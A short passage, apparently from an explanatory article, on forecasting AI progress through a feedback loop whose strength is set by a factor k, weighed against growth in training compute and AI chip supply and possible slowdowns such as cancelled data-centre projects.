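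But forecasters can underestimate progress whether *k* is above or below 1. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and the world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. With that much computing power added from outside, even a weak loop would advance quickly. That growth may slow. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and companies may run out of money to invest. If the supply of chips stopped growing, a loop with *k* well below 1 would soon slow down, while one with *k* above 1 could keep accelerating.
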